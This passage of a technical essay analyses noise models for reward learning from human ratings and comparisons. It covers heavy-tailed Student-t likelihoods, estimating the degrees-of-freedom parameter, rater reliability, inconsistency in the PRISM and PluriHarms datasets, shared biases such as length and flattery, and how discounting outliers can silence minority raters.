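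If careless raters click at random, two of them should rarely agree on the same reply. If one rater in five is careless, exactly two of a reply's three raters will be careless about 10% of the time. Two random ratings on a ten-point scale fall within a point of each other 28% of the time, so two careless raters will agree on fewer than 3% of replies. If careless raters tend to click the same number, that share can be several times higher.

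A rating of a similar reply can take the place of the third rating. Suppose the reply rated 2 and 9 (reply A) has a prior mean of 5.5, midway between the two ratings, and a prior variance of 9. The peaks are then at 3.0 and 8.0. Now someone gives reply B, a paraphrase of A, an 8. If the kernel gives A and B a correlation of 0.8, the lower peak disappears and the estimate for A is 8.1. If the correlation is only 0.3, both peaks remain, and the upper one is only 1.5 times as tall. With so few ratings, which rating the model discounts depends as much on the kernel as on the raters.

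### Why ν is hard to learn

Student-t distributions with different values of $\nu$ differ mainly in how often they produce extreme errors, so most ratings carry little information about $\nu$. With $n$ independent errors and an unknown $\sigma$, the standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately

$$\text{SE}(\hat\nu) \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}\left[\psi_1\!\left(\tfrac{\nu}{2}\right)-\psi_1\!\left(\tfrac{\nu+1}{2}\right)-\frac{2(\nu+3)}{\nu(\nu+1)^2}\right]^{-1/2},$$

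where $\psi_1$ is the trigamma function, the second derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. This follows from the information matrix that Ng and colleagues use, and it gives these values:

| True ν | 100 ratings | 1,000 ratings | 10,000 ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 76 | 24 | 7.6 |

A thousand ratings are enough to recognise tails as heavy as $\nu = 4$, but not to tell $\nu = 30$ from a Gaussian. (The approximation breaks down where the standard error exceeds $\nu$ itself, but the conclusion is the same.)

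*Bayesian Estimation of the Degrees of Freedom Parameter of the Student-t Distribution* (Hosszejni, 2021) simulated 1,000 observations with a true $\nu$ of 100 and used a prior with a mean of 5. Most of the posterior stayed closer to 5 than to 100, even though the centre and scale of the errors were known. *Max-and-Smooth* (2019) found that with 80 observations or fewer, the likelihood provided limited information about $\nu$, which also affected the estimates of other parameters.

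Estimating $\nu$ is harder in a reward model because the model must also estimate the rewards from the same ratings. A flexible model can fit some of the outliers, which makes the remaining residuals less heavy-tailed than the true errors. Ng and colleagues simulated 210 observations with a true $\nu$ of 2. Fixing $\nu$ at 3 or 4 gave the most accurate regression with 40 or 80 coefficients, but the best value was 7 with 120 coefficients. When they tried to estimate $\nu$ from 100 observations with 60 coefficients, the optimiser failed in 67% of runs, and some of the runs it reported as successful had not found the maximum.

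The Gaussian process studies had the same problem. Vanhatalo and colleagues estimated $\nu$ on only two of their four datasets (Neal's curve and the Boston house prices). They set $\nu$ to 4 for the other two, which contained too little information to estimate it. Jylänki and colleagues found that their estimate of $\nu$ was sensitive to the starting values of the other parameters. With the variational method that treats the noise variances as independent, $\nu$ often drifted slowly upwards, towards a Gaussian likelihood.

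### Fixing ν, using a prior or averaging

Fixing $\nu$ is the simplest remedy, and the exact value often matters little. For the earlier ratings of 7, 7, 8, 6 and 1 with $\sigma = 1$, the estimate is 5.8 under a Gaussian, 6.61 with $\nu = 10$, 6.79 with $\nu = 4$ and 6.87 with $\nu = 2$. Most of the improvement comes from having heavy tails at all. Jylänki and colleagues chose $\nu = 4$ as a default because it allows for outliers but still gives the errors a finite variance.

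An informative prior lets the data change $\nu$ if they contain enough evidence, but statisticians disagree about which prior to use. Vallejos and Steel (2013), in *On posterior propriety for the Student-t linear regression model under Jeffreys priors*, showed that the Jeffreys-rule prior, a standard "objective" choice, doesn't give a valid posterior, although a variant that treats the regression coefficients separately does. *Bayesian inversion with Student's t priors based on Gaussian scale mixtures* (2024) describes a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 0.1 as a popular choice. This prior has a mean of 20 and puts only 6% of its probability below 4, so with few ratings it discounts outliers much less than fixing $\nu$ at 4 does.

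*Penalising model component complexity* (2014) objects to any prior on $\nu$ with a finite mean, including this gamma distribution. Such a prior has zero density at the Gaussian when expressed in terms of each Student-t's distance from the Gaussian, so it pushes the model towards heavy tails even when the data don't support them. The paper's alternative has its highest density at the Gaussian, so heavy tails need support from the data. That seems sensible for a large dataset, but with two ratings per reply and good reason to expect some careless clicks, a modeller may prefer to assume heavy tails from the start.

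The third remedy is to average over several values of $\nu$. Jylänki and colleagues fitted the model at 15 values between 1.5 and 20 and weighted each fit by its approximate posterior probability. On two datasets, the averaged predictions were significantly better than those from fixing $\nu$ at 4 or optimising it, and they were not significantly worse on any dataset. However, averaging took about 16 times as long as a single fit with $\nu$ fixed.

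None of these remedies helps much if the outliers don't roughly follow a Student-t distribution. In one test, Ng and colleagues set 30% of 300 responses to either 5 or −5 and fitted 80 coefficients. Estimating $\nu$ gave errors about as large as those from ordinary least squares. Careless raters who always click one end of a scale could produce a similar pattern.

### When a sharp change in reward looks like noise

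A change in the noise scale $\sigma$ can partly offset a change in $\nu$. *Robust Heteroskedastic Matrix Factorization* (Hilder, Hogg and colleagues, 2026) uses a Student-t likelihood to find unusual stars from their spectra, and its fit depends only on the product $\nu\sigma^2$. The same is true of a reply's estimated reward under a flat prior, so $\nu=4$ with $\sigma=1$ gives the same estimates as $\nu=1$ with $\sigma=2$. A Gaussian process prior and the overall distribution of the residuals both provide information that distinguishes $\nu$ from $\sigma$, but the two parameters remain hard to separate. At $\nu = 4$, the correlation between their estimates is 0.66.

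The kernel's length-scale adds a third way to explain the same data. Suppose many ratings have established that a reply about a medicine has a reward of 8. A new reply is almost identical but gives ten times the correct dose, and a careful rater gives it a 2. The prior mean is 5.5, the prior variance is 9, $\sigma = 1$ and $\nu = 4$. With a long length-scale, the two replies' rewards have a prior correlation of 0.95, and the estimated reward for the dangerous reply is 7.1 with the Student-t likelihood and 5.1 with the Gaussian. After three careful raters have each given it a 2, the Student-t estimate is still 4.7. With a length-scale about five times shorter, the correlation is 0.3 and a single rating of 2 lowers the Student-t estimate to 2.4.

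In principle, the marginal likelihood should favour the shorter length-scale, but heavy tails weaken the evidence for it. Under Gaussian noise, the rating of 2 is about 1,700 times more probable with the short length-scale than with the long one. Under Student-t noise, it is only 28 times more probable, because large rating errors are more plausible. If most other replies vary smoothly, their ratings can easily outweigh odds of 28 to 1. The model then keeps the long length-scale and treats the warning about the dose as noise.

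Length-scale and noise can be hard to separate even in Gaussian models. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that the marginal likelihood usually estimates both reliably, but that many datasets fit either a smooth function with a lot of noise or a rapidly varying one with little. *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters* (2022) shows that when data are sparse or noisy, the marginal likelihood may have no clear maximum. It may also have ridges along which very different settings fit about equally well, and more data don't always remove these ridges. In an example in *Noise Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression* (2022), an optimiser started very near the right noise level converged slowly, and from a slightly different start it ended at the edge of the allowed range.

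A Student-t model can fail more severely by treating a very large number of observations as outliers. Jylänki and colleagues warn that this can happen when a small $\nu$ is combined with a $\sigma$ that is too small and a length-scale that is too long. The fit may still look good because the model gives little weight to the observations that contradict it.

Hilder and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity, in which their method treats a small group of similar stars as either a real type or outliers, depending on how flexible the model is. They conclude that the data alone cannot settle this, and that someone has to decide which structure is interesting. In the medicine example, a person who knows about doses would see at once that the low rating was correct.

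### What comparisons reveal about the noise

Comparisons contain even less information about the noise than ratings do. If each reply has its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, Thurstone's model becomes

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \Phi\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\sqrt{s(A)^2+s(B)^2}}\right).$$

Multiplying every reward and every $s$ by ten leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons identify only the ratio of the reward scale to the noise scale. The same holds for the t-link. If raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A may be slightly better with little noise or much better with a lot of noise.

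Comparisons provide only a little information about the shape of the noise. Suppose A beats B 84% of the time and B beats C 84% of the time. A should then beat C 97.7% of the time under the probit link, 96.5% under the logistic link, 95.7% under the t-link with $\nu=4$ and 91.5% under the Cauchy link. Telling the logistic link from the t-link this way would take more than 2,000 comparisons of A and C, even if the other two win rates were known exactly. Few datasets repeat a pair that often, so estimating $\nu$ from comparisons requires using the kernel to pool many pairs, and an error in the kernel can then look like a heavy tail.

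*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* solves the scale problem by adding two yes-or-no labels to individual replies. These anchors record whether the reply's perceived quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the values at which $\Phi$ equals the two probabilities of a yes, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

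For example, suppose the thresholds are 4 and 7, and 90% of judgements put a reply above 4 and 40% put it above 7. Then $z_1 = 1.28$ and $z_2 = -0.25$, so $s$ is about 1.95 and the reward is about 6.5. With Gaussian noise, two thresholds are enough because each reply has two unknowns, the reward and $s$. With Student-t noise and an unknown $\nu$, two thresholds would no longer be enough, though a third could help. A rating from 1 to 5 has four thresholds built in.

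In the experiments, anchors usually improved accuracy. A reward model based on Llama-3.2 3B and trained on MultiPref scored 71.7% on RewardBench with Bradley-Terry and 73.2% with a separate variance for each reply but no anchors. With anchors, it scored between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on where the anchor labels came from. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, one of the anchored models scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%. Anchors also weakened the strong correlation between predicted rewards and noise levels.

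These results are weak evidence about human noise, because the anchor labels came from another reward model and from language models acting as judges. The models without anchors lacked that information, so some of the gain may come from copying a stronger judge. The labels also came from cutting a single score at two thresholds, so they don't measure how much people disagree about a reply. Measuring that would require several people to label the same replies.

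### How much the raters must overlap

Estimating a rater's reliability requires some link between that person's answers and other people's. If one person rates only replies about cooking and another rates only replies about law, a low average from the second could mean that the legal replies are worse or that the rater is harsher. A third person who rates both kinds of reply can provide the link. A kernel can also provide it if the replies are similar enough, but the reliability estimates then depend on the kernel's length-scale.

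*A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (Han, Xu and Chen, 2020) studies the corresponding question for items. If the graph linking every compared pair of items falls into separate pieces, the comparisons don't determine how scores in one piece relate to scores in another. When an experimenter picks pairs at random among $n$ items, connecting the graph takes at least about $\log n$ comparisons per item, or about 7 for 1,000 items. The paper proves that the estimated scores all converge to the true ones if the number of comparisons per item grows like $(\log n)^3$. The theorem covers the probit and logistic links but not the t-link, whose likelihood is not log-concave.

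Language model datasets usually compare replies to the same prompt, so this graph has at least one separate piece per prompt, and only the features of the replies connect the pieces. The theorem also concerns items rather than raters. Even when the graph of items is connected, raters may judge too few of the same comparisons for anyone to assess the raters themselves.

With two raters, the differences between their ratings reveal only the sum of their noise variances. Three raters who score the same replies are enough to separate them, provided their errors are independent and any constant offsets have been removed. If $D_{jk}$ is the mean squared difference between raters $j$ and $k$, then $D_{jk} = V_j + V_k$, so

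$$V_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_{12}+D_{13}-D_{23}).$$

If the mean squared difference is 2 between the first two raters and 5 between each of them and the third, the variances are 1, 1 and 4. The three don't all have to rate the same replies, as long as each pair has enough replies in common. But if two careless raters make the same mistakes, the formula gives them low variances and the careful rater a high one, just as two matching ratings of 2 outweighed a 9.

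How well a model can estimate a rater's reliability also depends on how many answers that rater gives. Even if the true rewards were known, an estimate of a rater's variance from 20 ratings would have a standard error of about 32%. For comparisons with known answers, the estimated reliability of a rater who is right 80% of the time would have a standard error of 9 percentage points after 20 answers and 5 points after 64. These are best cases, since the model normally has to infer the right answers, and close pairs provide little evidence about carelessness. In the experiment on debate arguments where Crowd-BT did poorly, each person supplied only about 11 training comparisons, which would give a standard error of 12 points even with an answer key. A few dozen answers per rater, with two or more other people judging the same items, therefore seems a reasonable minimum for detecting very careless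 raters, while finer distinctions need hundreds of answers per rater.

### Checking the noise model

The most direct check is to show some people the same reply twice, far enough apart that they are unlikely to remember their first rating. Half the mean squared difference between the two ratings estimates the noise variance without relying on the kernel. If the fitted $\sigma$ is much larger than this suggests, the model is probably treating systematic effects, such as differences between raters or a sharp change in the reward, as noise. Repeats don't reveal a rater's constant bias, because it cancels in the difference.

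Getting a new rating also helps when a reply's existing ratings have very low weights. In the medicine example, a 2 from a second rater would be strong evidence of a sharp change, even though the fitted estimate would still be 6.2. Hilder and colleagues recommend looking for patterns that many residuals share. If most of the discounted ratings concern medical replies, the kernel is probably missing a feature that matters to raters.

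The modeller can test the model of the raters by holding out some answers from every rater, predicting them, and computing the log predictive density separately for each person. If a few people account for most of the poor predictions, giving each rater a separate variance or bias is likely to help. For comparisons, the modeller can group held-out choices by how confident the model was. If raters contradict even near-certain predictions at a roughly constant rate, a flip model is likely to fit better than a t-link.

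A high score on held-out answers doesn't prove that the rewards are right, because those answers contain the same kinds of careless clicks and shared biases as the training data. A model can predict a biased rater well by learning the bias. A small set of replies that careful raters have judged independently gives a better test of the rewards.

Refitting under several noise models shows how much the unknown parameters matter. For ratings, useful models to try would be Gaussian noise, Student-t noise with $\nu$ at 2, 4 and 10, and a separate variance for each rater, and for comparison data, probit, logistic and flip models. Each would be fitted from more than one starting length-scale. If the fits rank the replies in nearly the same order, the choice of $\nu$ hardly matters. Where they disagree, as they would about the reply rated 2 and 9, another rating is likely to help more than a better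 estimate of $\nu$. Jylänki and colleagues add that when expectation propagation needs its slow backup algorithm, the noise model may not suit the data.

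## Whether inconsistent raters are few and their answers are errors

When a model predicts some raters badly, those raters may be careless or may disagree with the others. A Student-t likelihood treats both carelessness and disagreement as error. It relies on most answers scattering around one shared reward (the first premise) and on the errors centring on that reward (the fourth premise). The PRISM and PluriHarms ratings provide some evidence on both premises.

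### How often raters contradict themselves

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, argue that the same happens when people rate chatbots. They looked for pairs of prompts with similar meanings and counted a pair as inconsistent if the same rater's scores for the two differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found that 19.9% of the pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. For the median rater, the share of inconsistent pairs was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

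Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 8.3 points, equivalent to less than one point on a ten-point scale, would produce the same 19.9% rate, so it does not imply that the raters were unusually careless. PRISM raters also moved a slider without seeing the number, so they could not deliberately repeat an exact score.

The choice of pairs is a bigger problem. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, only 65 consisted of two identical chatbot answers, and in 44 of those the same language model had written both. One person in these 44 cases scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the content gave nobody a plausible basis for a preference. But they examined only pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often people contradict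 themselves on an exact repeat.

The median of 56.4% is probably a poor measure of inconsistency. It appears to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, about 31 per rater. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) explain in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that each person held about six conversations and scored up to four chatbots' answers to each opening prompt. Four answers make six pairs, so six conversations make up to 36 pairs. The larger pool therefore seems to consist mostly of pairs of different answers to the same prompt, and scoring a good answer above a bad one is not inconsistent.

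*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) has a different weakness. In it, 100 people in the United States scored the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 (harmless) to 100. Only seven pairs of requests passed the similarity threshold, so a single pair can change a rater's own rate by 14 percentage points. In four of the seven pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues thought one request was more harmful, for example because it concerned younger children, so a careful rater should score the two differently. Their breakdown implies that about 106 of the 240 large gaps ran in the direction they expected.

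### The shape of the errors

Each of the other three pairs is one request worded two ways, which makes them a clearer test. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

These pairs also allow a rough check on the tails. If the gaps followed a Gaussian or a Cauchy distribution ($\nu = 1$), the share above 15 points would determine the share above 30. The last two columns give the share above 30 that each distribution predicts.

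| Subject of the request | Gaps above 15 | Gaps above 30 | Gaussian prediction | Cauchy prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank executives' education | 11.0% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 36.7% | 22.2% | 7.1% | 20.0% |
| Overriding reactor controls | 41.8% | 24.2% | 10.5% | 23.4% |

The Cauchy predictions are close and the Gaussian ones are far too low, which suggests that a heavy-tailed likelihood fits human ratings well. The evidence is limited, with 90 to 100 raters per pair. A mixture of steady and erratic raters would also produce this pattern, because each rater supplies only one gap per pair.

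Part of the reactor gap comes from the wording's effect on the whole group, not from individual error. Raters gave the first wording an average of 79.6 and the second 64.7, a difference of about 15 points.

### No separate group of careless raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also computed an inconsistency ratio for every PluriHarms rater. They grouped the requests into themes such as child harm or privacy, then divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme by the variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores. A ratio of 1 means the theme explains nothing about how the rater scores.

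Most raters averaged below 1, and the averages formed one continuous spread with no separate cluster of bad raters. Age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of this variation. In the study's statistical model, differences between raters accounted for about 11% of the variance in the ratio, and differences between themes for 51%. The 11% probably understates how much raters differ, since dividing by a person's own variance removes differences in general noisiness. A developer therefore can't count on finding a few careless raters and removing them.

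*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the PRISM raters, suggests much the same. It brought back 530 of them after two years and showed them what they had written about how a chatbot should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. The same people then talked to four chatbots at once and both rated and ranked them. The rating and the ranking picked the same favourite only 68.8% of the time, where chance would give 25%. Many people with stable general views therefore give inconsistent answers in particular cases. This suits a likelihood that treats each rating separately, although the returning raters may be more conscientious than those who did not return.

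### Steadier raters gave higher harm scores

In PluriHarms, the half of raters with the lower inconsistency ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65. If inconsistency were harmless noise, both halves would give the same scores on average.

Any noise model that gives steadier raters more weight will therefore raise the harm scores. For example, if each rater in the erratic half counts half as much as one in the steadier half, the average rises by 2.2 points. This is a correction only if the steadier half is right, and PluriHarms contains no independent measure of harm to check that against.

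The ratio is also a doubtful measure of consistency, because it doesn't count contradictions. Li and colleagues deliberately generated requests at many levels of harm, so a careful person's scores should vary within a theme. Two raters who never contradict themselves can still have very different ratios. Suppose the first uses the whole scale evenly and gives six requests in a dangerous theme 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The second always scores 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100, so those six get 80, 90 and then four scores of 100. The first rater's ratio is 0.32 and the second's is 0.10. The second looks three times as consistent only because scores can't go above 100.

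The order reverses in a theme of mild requests, which the first rater scores from 0 to 50. The ratios there are 0.32 and 0.51. The net effect therefore depends on the mix of themes. Ghafouri and colleagues report no check for this effect, so the 13.2 points could come partly from the ceiling of the scale.

Their most quoted figure is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. They repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority, with 50 points as the cutoff. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests when they drew only from the steadier half and for 11 when they drew only from the more erratic half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Filtering out the inconsistent raters flips only the 17, or 11.3%.

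Even that is hard to interpret, because Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of their requests to fall near the middle of the harm range, where a few votes decide the verdict. Two random halves of the raters would also disagree on some requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many. They don't establish whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

### Why heavy tails leave a shared error in place

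Suppose every rater overrates a reply by the same amount $b$, so that each rating is $y = r + b + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ symmetric around zero. With many ratings, the estimate $\hat r$ settles where the average influence is zero:

$$E[\psi(y-\hat r)] = 0.$$

With a Gaussian, Huber or Student-t likelihood, positive and negative residuals of equal size pull the estimate equally hard in opposite directions. These pulls cancel at $\hat r = r + b$, however heavy the tails are. More ratings only make the model more certain of this wrong value. The likelihood depends on $r$ and $b$ only through their sum, so no noise distribution can separate them without outside information, such as replies whose true reward an expert has established.

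If most but not all raters share the error, heavy tails make the estimate worse, as they did when two careless ratings of 2 outweighed a careful 9. Suppose seven raters give a long, empty reply an 8 because it looks thorough, and three careful raters give it the 5 it deserves. With a flat prior, $\nu = 4$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the Gaussian estimate is 7.1 and the Student-t estimate is 7.9.

Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to the objection that a richer noise model could handle the problems they describe. But they reply that these errors vary systematically with prompt wording and task design, so the noise model would have to represent those patterns explicitly. That seems right, and it means adding terms for wording or length to the model instead of changing its tails.

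Length is a likely source of shared error. In the PRISM-X experiment, every extra 100 characters in a chatbot's first answer multiplied the odds that people would choose it by 1.57, which equals 0.45 units of reward under Bradley-Terry. Flattery may be another source. With length held constant, one extra point of sycophancy, graded by a language model on a ten-point scale, was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. Kirk and colleagues worry about how such flattery affects people over time. But whether the raters are in error depends on what the reward is supposed to measure, and they may be accurate if it is meant to measure immediate enjoyment.

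Another possible source is the raters' condition. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to favour replies that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the answers come from raters in this state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the comforting reply by $\delta$. The overall probability then rises by $f\delta$, however many raters there are. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even choice becomes 53 to 47 in favour of the comforting reply, and Bradley-Terry gives that reply an extra 0.12 units of reward.

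Training a language model on the reward can magnify this small difference. In their formula, training multiplies the odds of producing the comforting reply by $\exp(0.12/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds more than triple. Neither a t-link nor a flip model would help with such an evenly matched pair.

Shared working conditions would also make the errors correlated. If raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, a thousand raters provide only as much information as 48 independent ones. All of these numbers are illustrative. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain affects people who compare chatbot replies. They propose checking whether raters' choices drift as they see more distressing prompts.

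### Inconsistency is not dissent

An inconsistent rater gives the same reply conflicting scores, while a dissenting rater consistently disagrees with others. Suppose most people give a reply a 7. One rater gives it a 2 today and a 9 next week, and another gives it a 2 both times. Both have a residual of −5 today, so a Student-t likelihood gives their ratings the same low weight. Distinguishing the two raters requires repeated items or a longer record of their ratings.

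Consistent answers are not necessarily useful, though. The bored rater who gives everything a 6 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater can also consistently apply their own interpretation of the instructions, such as taking "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive when others take it to mean informative.

Discounting dissenting raters can change which reply a reward model scores highest. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For poorer students, that information may decide whether they can afford college.

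To put numbers on this, take 100 raters, of whom 10 need the grant. Reply A explains it and reply B covers something else. Of the other 90 raters, 45 give A a 6 and 45 give it a 7, and all 90 give B a 7. The 10 who need the grant give A a 10 and B a 2, and they would do so every time. With a flat prior, $\nu = 4$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the estimates are:

| Fit | Reply A (grant) | Reply B | Preferred reply |
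| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian, all raters | 6.85 | 6.50 | A |
| Student-t, all raters | 6.56 | 6.98 | B |
| The 90 raters alone | 6.50 | 7.00 | B |

The Gaussian model averages in the minority's ratings, and their strong view outweighs the majority's mild preference. The Student-t model's estimates are within a tenth of a point of what they would be without the minority's ratings. For reply B, it gives the 10% of raters who need the grant 0.4% of the total weight.

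Giving each rater a separate variance could reduce this minority's influence even further. Suppose everyone rates 20 replies, 4 of them about financial aid. A dissenter has residuals of size 5 on those 4 and ordinary residuals of size 0.5 on the other 16. Because all 20 of the dissenter's ratings share one variance, each gets a weight of 0.23, compared with 4 for a typical rater's. The dissenter's ratings of replies about other topics, such as cooking or grammar, therefore also have almost no influence.

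The minority also loses out when raters compare outputs instead of scoring them. In the example, 45 people prefer B, 45 see no difference and 10 prefer A. If the undecided split evenly, B wins 67.5% of the time, and Bradley-Terry ranks it first because comparisons don't measure how strongly people prefer one output. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, Bradley-Terry ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons an output wins against all the others. Least-squares regression on ratings instead converges to the average reward across people. Their paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that influences an answer but is missing from the model's inputs, such as a student's income.

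### The case for discounting

Including every rater in the average also has drawbacks. The person who scored the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100 wasn't expressing a minority view, but a developer who protects every unusual rating will protect those scores too.

Heavy tails also limit what raters can gain by exaggerating. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when people's values differ, raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences to sway the model. Suppose nine people give a reply a 5 and a tenth thinks it deserves a 7. Under a Gaussian likelihood, the tenth person can raise the estimate from 5.2 to 5.5 by claiming a 10. Under a Student-t with $\nu = 4$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the same exaggeration lowers the estimate from 5.05 to 5.02. But someone who sincerely thinks the reply deserves a 10 has just as little effect.

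One shared reward may also be a decent approximation for everyday chatbot use. Kirk and colleagues compared a language model trained on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences with one that also learned a representation of each person. On a 0–100 scale, people rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the untailored starting model and the personal one 5.8 points above it, a difference of only about 1.5 points. The two models did not differ significantly in people's rankings. Better methods or more data per person might widen the gap, since most people had supplied only about six conversations.

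### The case for modelling groups or individuals

On contested questions, personal differences matter more. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 one hundred scored requests from PluriHarms and asked it to predict scores for the other fifty. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error in predicting a rater's scores was 0.196 when the examples carried that rater's own scores, 0.254 when they carried the group's average scores, and 0.263 when it had no examples. Some of the improvement must come from differences in how people use the scale, which PEBS corrects without assuming any difference in values. The requests also came from a process designed to find disagreement, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary prompts.

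One response is to estimate a distribution of rewards for each output instead of a single value, which can reveal hidden context even when nobody has recorded it. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this method, distributional preference learning, on HH, whose raters had judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and it detected the conflict between the two. They then made the reward model risk-averse, so that it favoured replies with a better worst case. This greatly reduced how often it preferred the harmful answers that users get by jailbreaking, or tricking, a chatbot.

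In the grant example, the lowest-scoring tenth of raters give A a 6 and B a 2, so a risk-averse person would choose A. But careless clicks may also widen the distribution, and the method doesn't distinguish them from real disagreement. A few people who always click 1 could make a good reply look risky.

If the data identify the raters, the model can give each one a personal reward. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the reward of output $x$ for person $h$ as

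$$r_h(x) = \phi(x)^\top w_h,$$

where the features $\phi$ are common to everyone and the weights $w_h$ belong to one person. The features play the same role as the shared preference patterns in Simpson and Gurevych's model of taste, except that a language model learns them. For a new user, the features stay fixed and only $w_h$ needs fitting, which is ordinary logistic regression on that person's choices.

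Barreto and colleagues simulated 120 raters who placed different weights on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. When groups of raters had opposite preferences, a single reward model for everyone predicted new users' choices no better than chance. After seeing between 10 and 90 of a new user's choices, the feature model predicted that user's preferences about as well as it had when raters largely agreed. When raters did largely agree, personalising helped with only one of the three new users tested. The researchers also used eight existing reward models as stand-ins for raters, but no experiment involved people directly. The simulated raters never clicked at random, so the results don't show how well the method works for someone who is both unusual and careless.

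A model can combine a separate reward for each rater with a heavy-tailed likelihood. If it measures each residual from the rater's own reward, a 10 for reply A from a student who needs the grant is no longer an outlier, but a 1 the same student clicks by mistake is. The likelihood then discounts ratings that contradict the rater's other answers, rather than ratings that differ from other people's. This requires enough answers from each person to establish what that person normally thinks. For people who have given only a few answers, the model would have to use ratings from similar people, and a dissenter with few similar raters in the data would again look like a source of noise.
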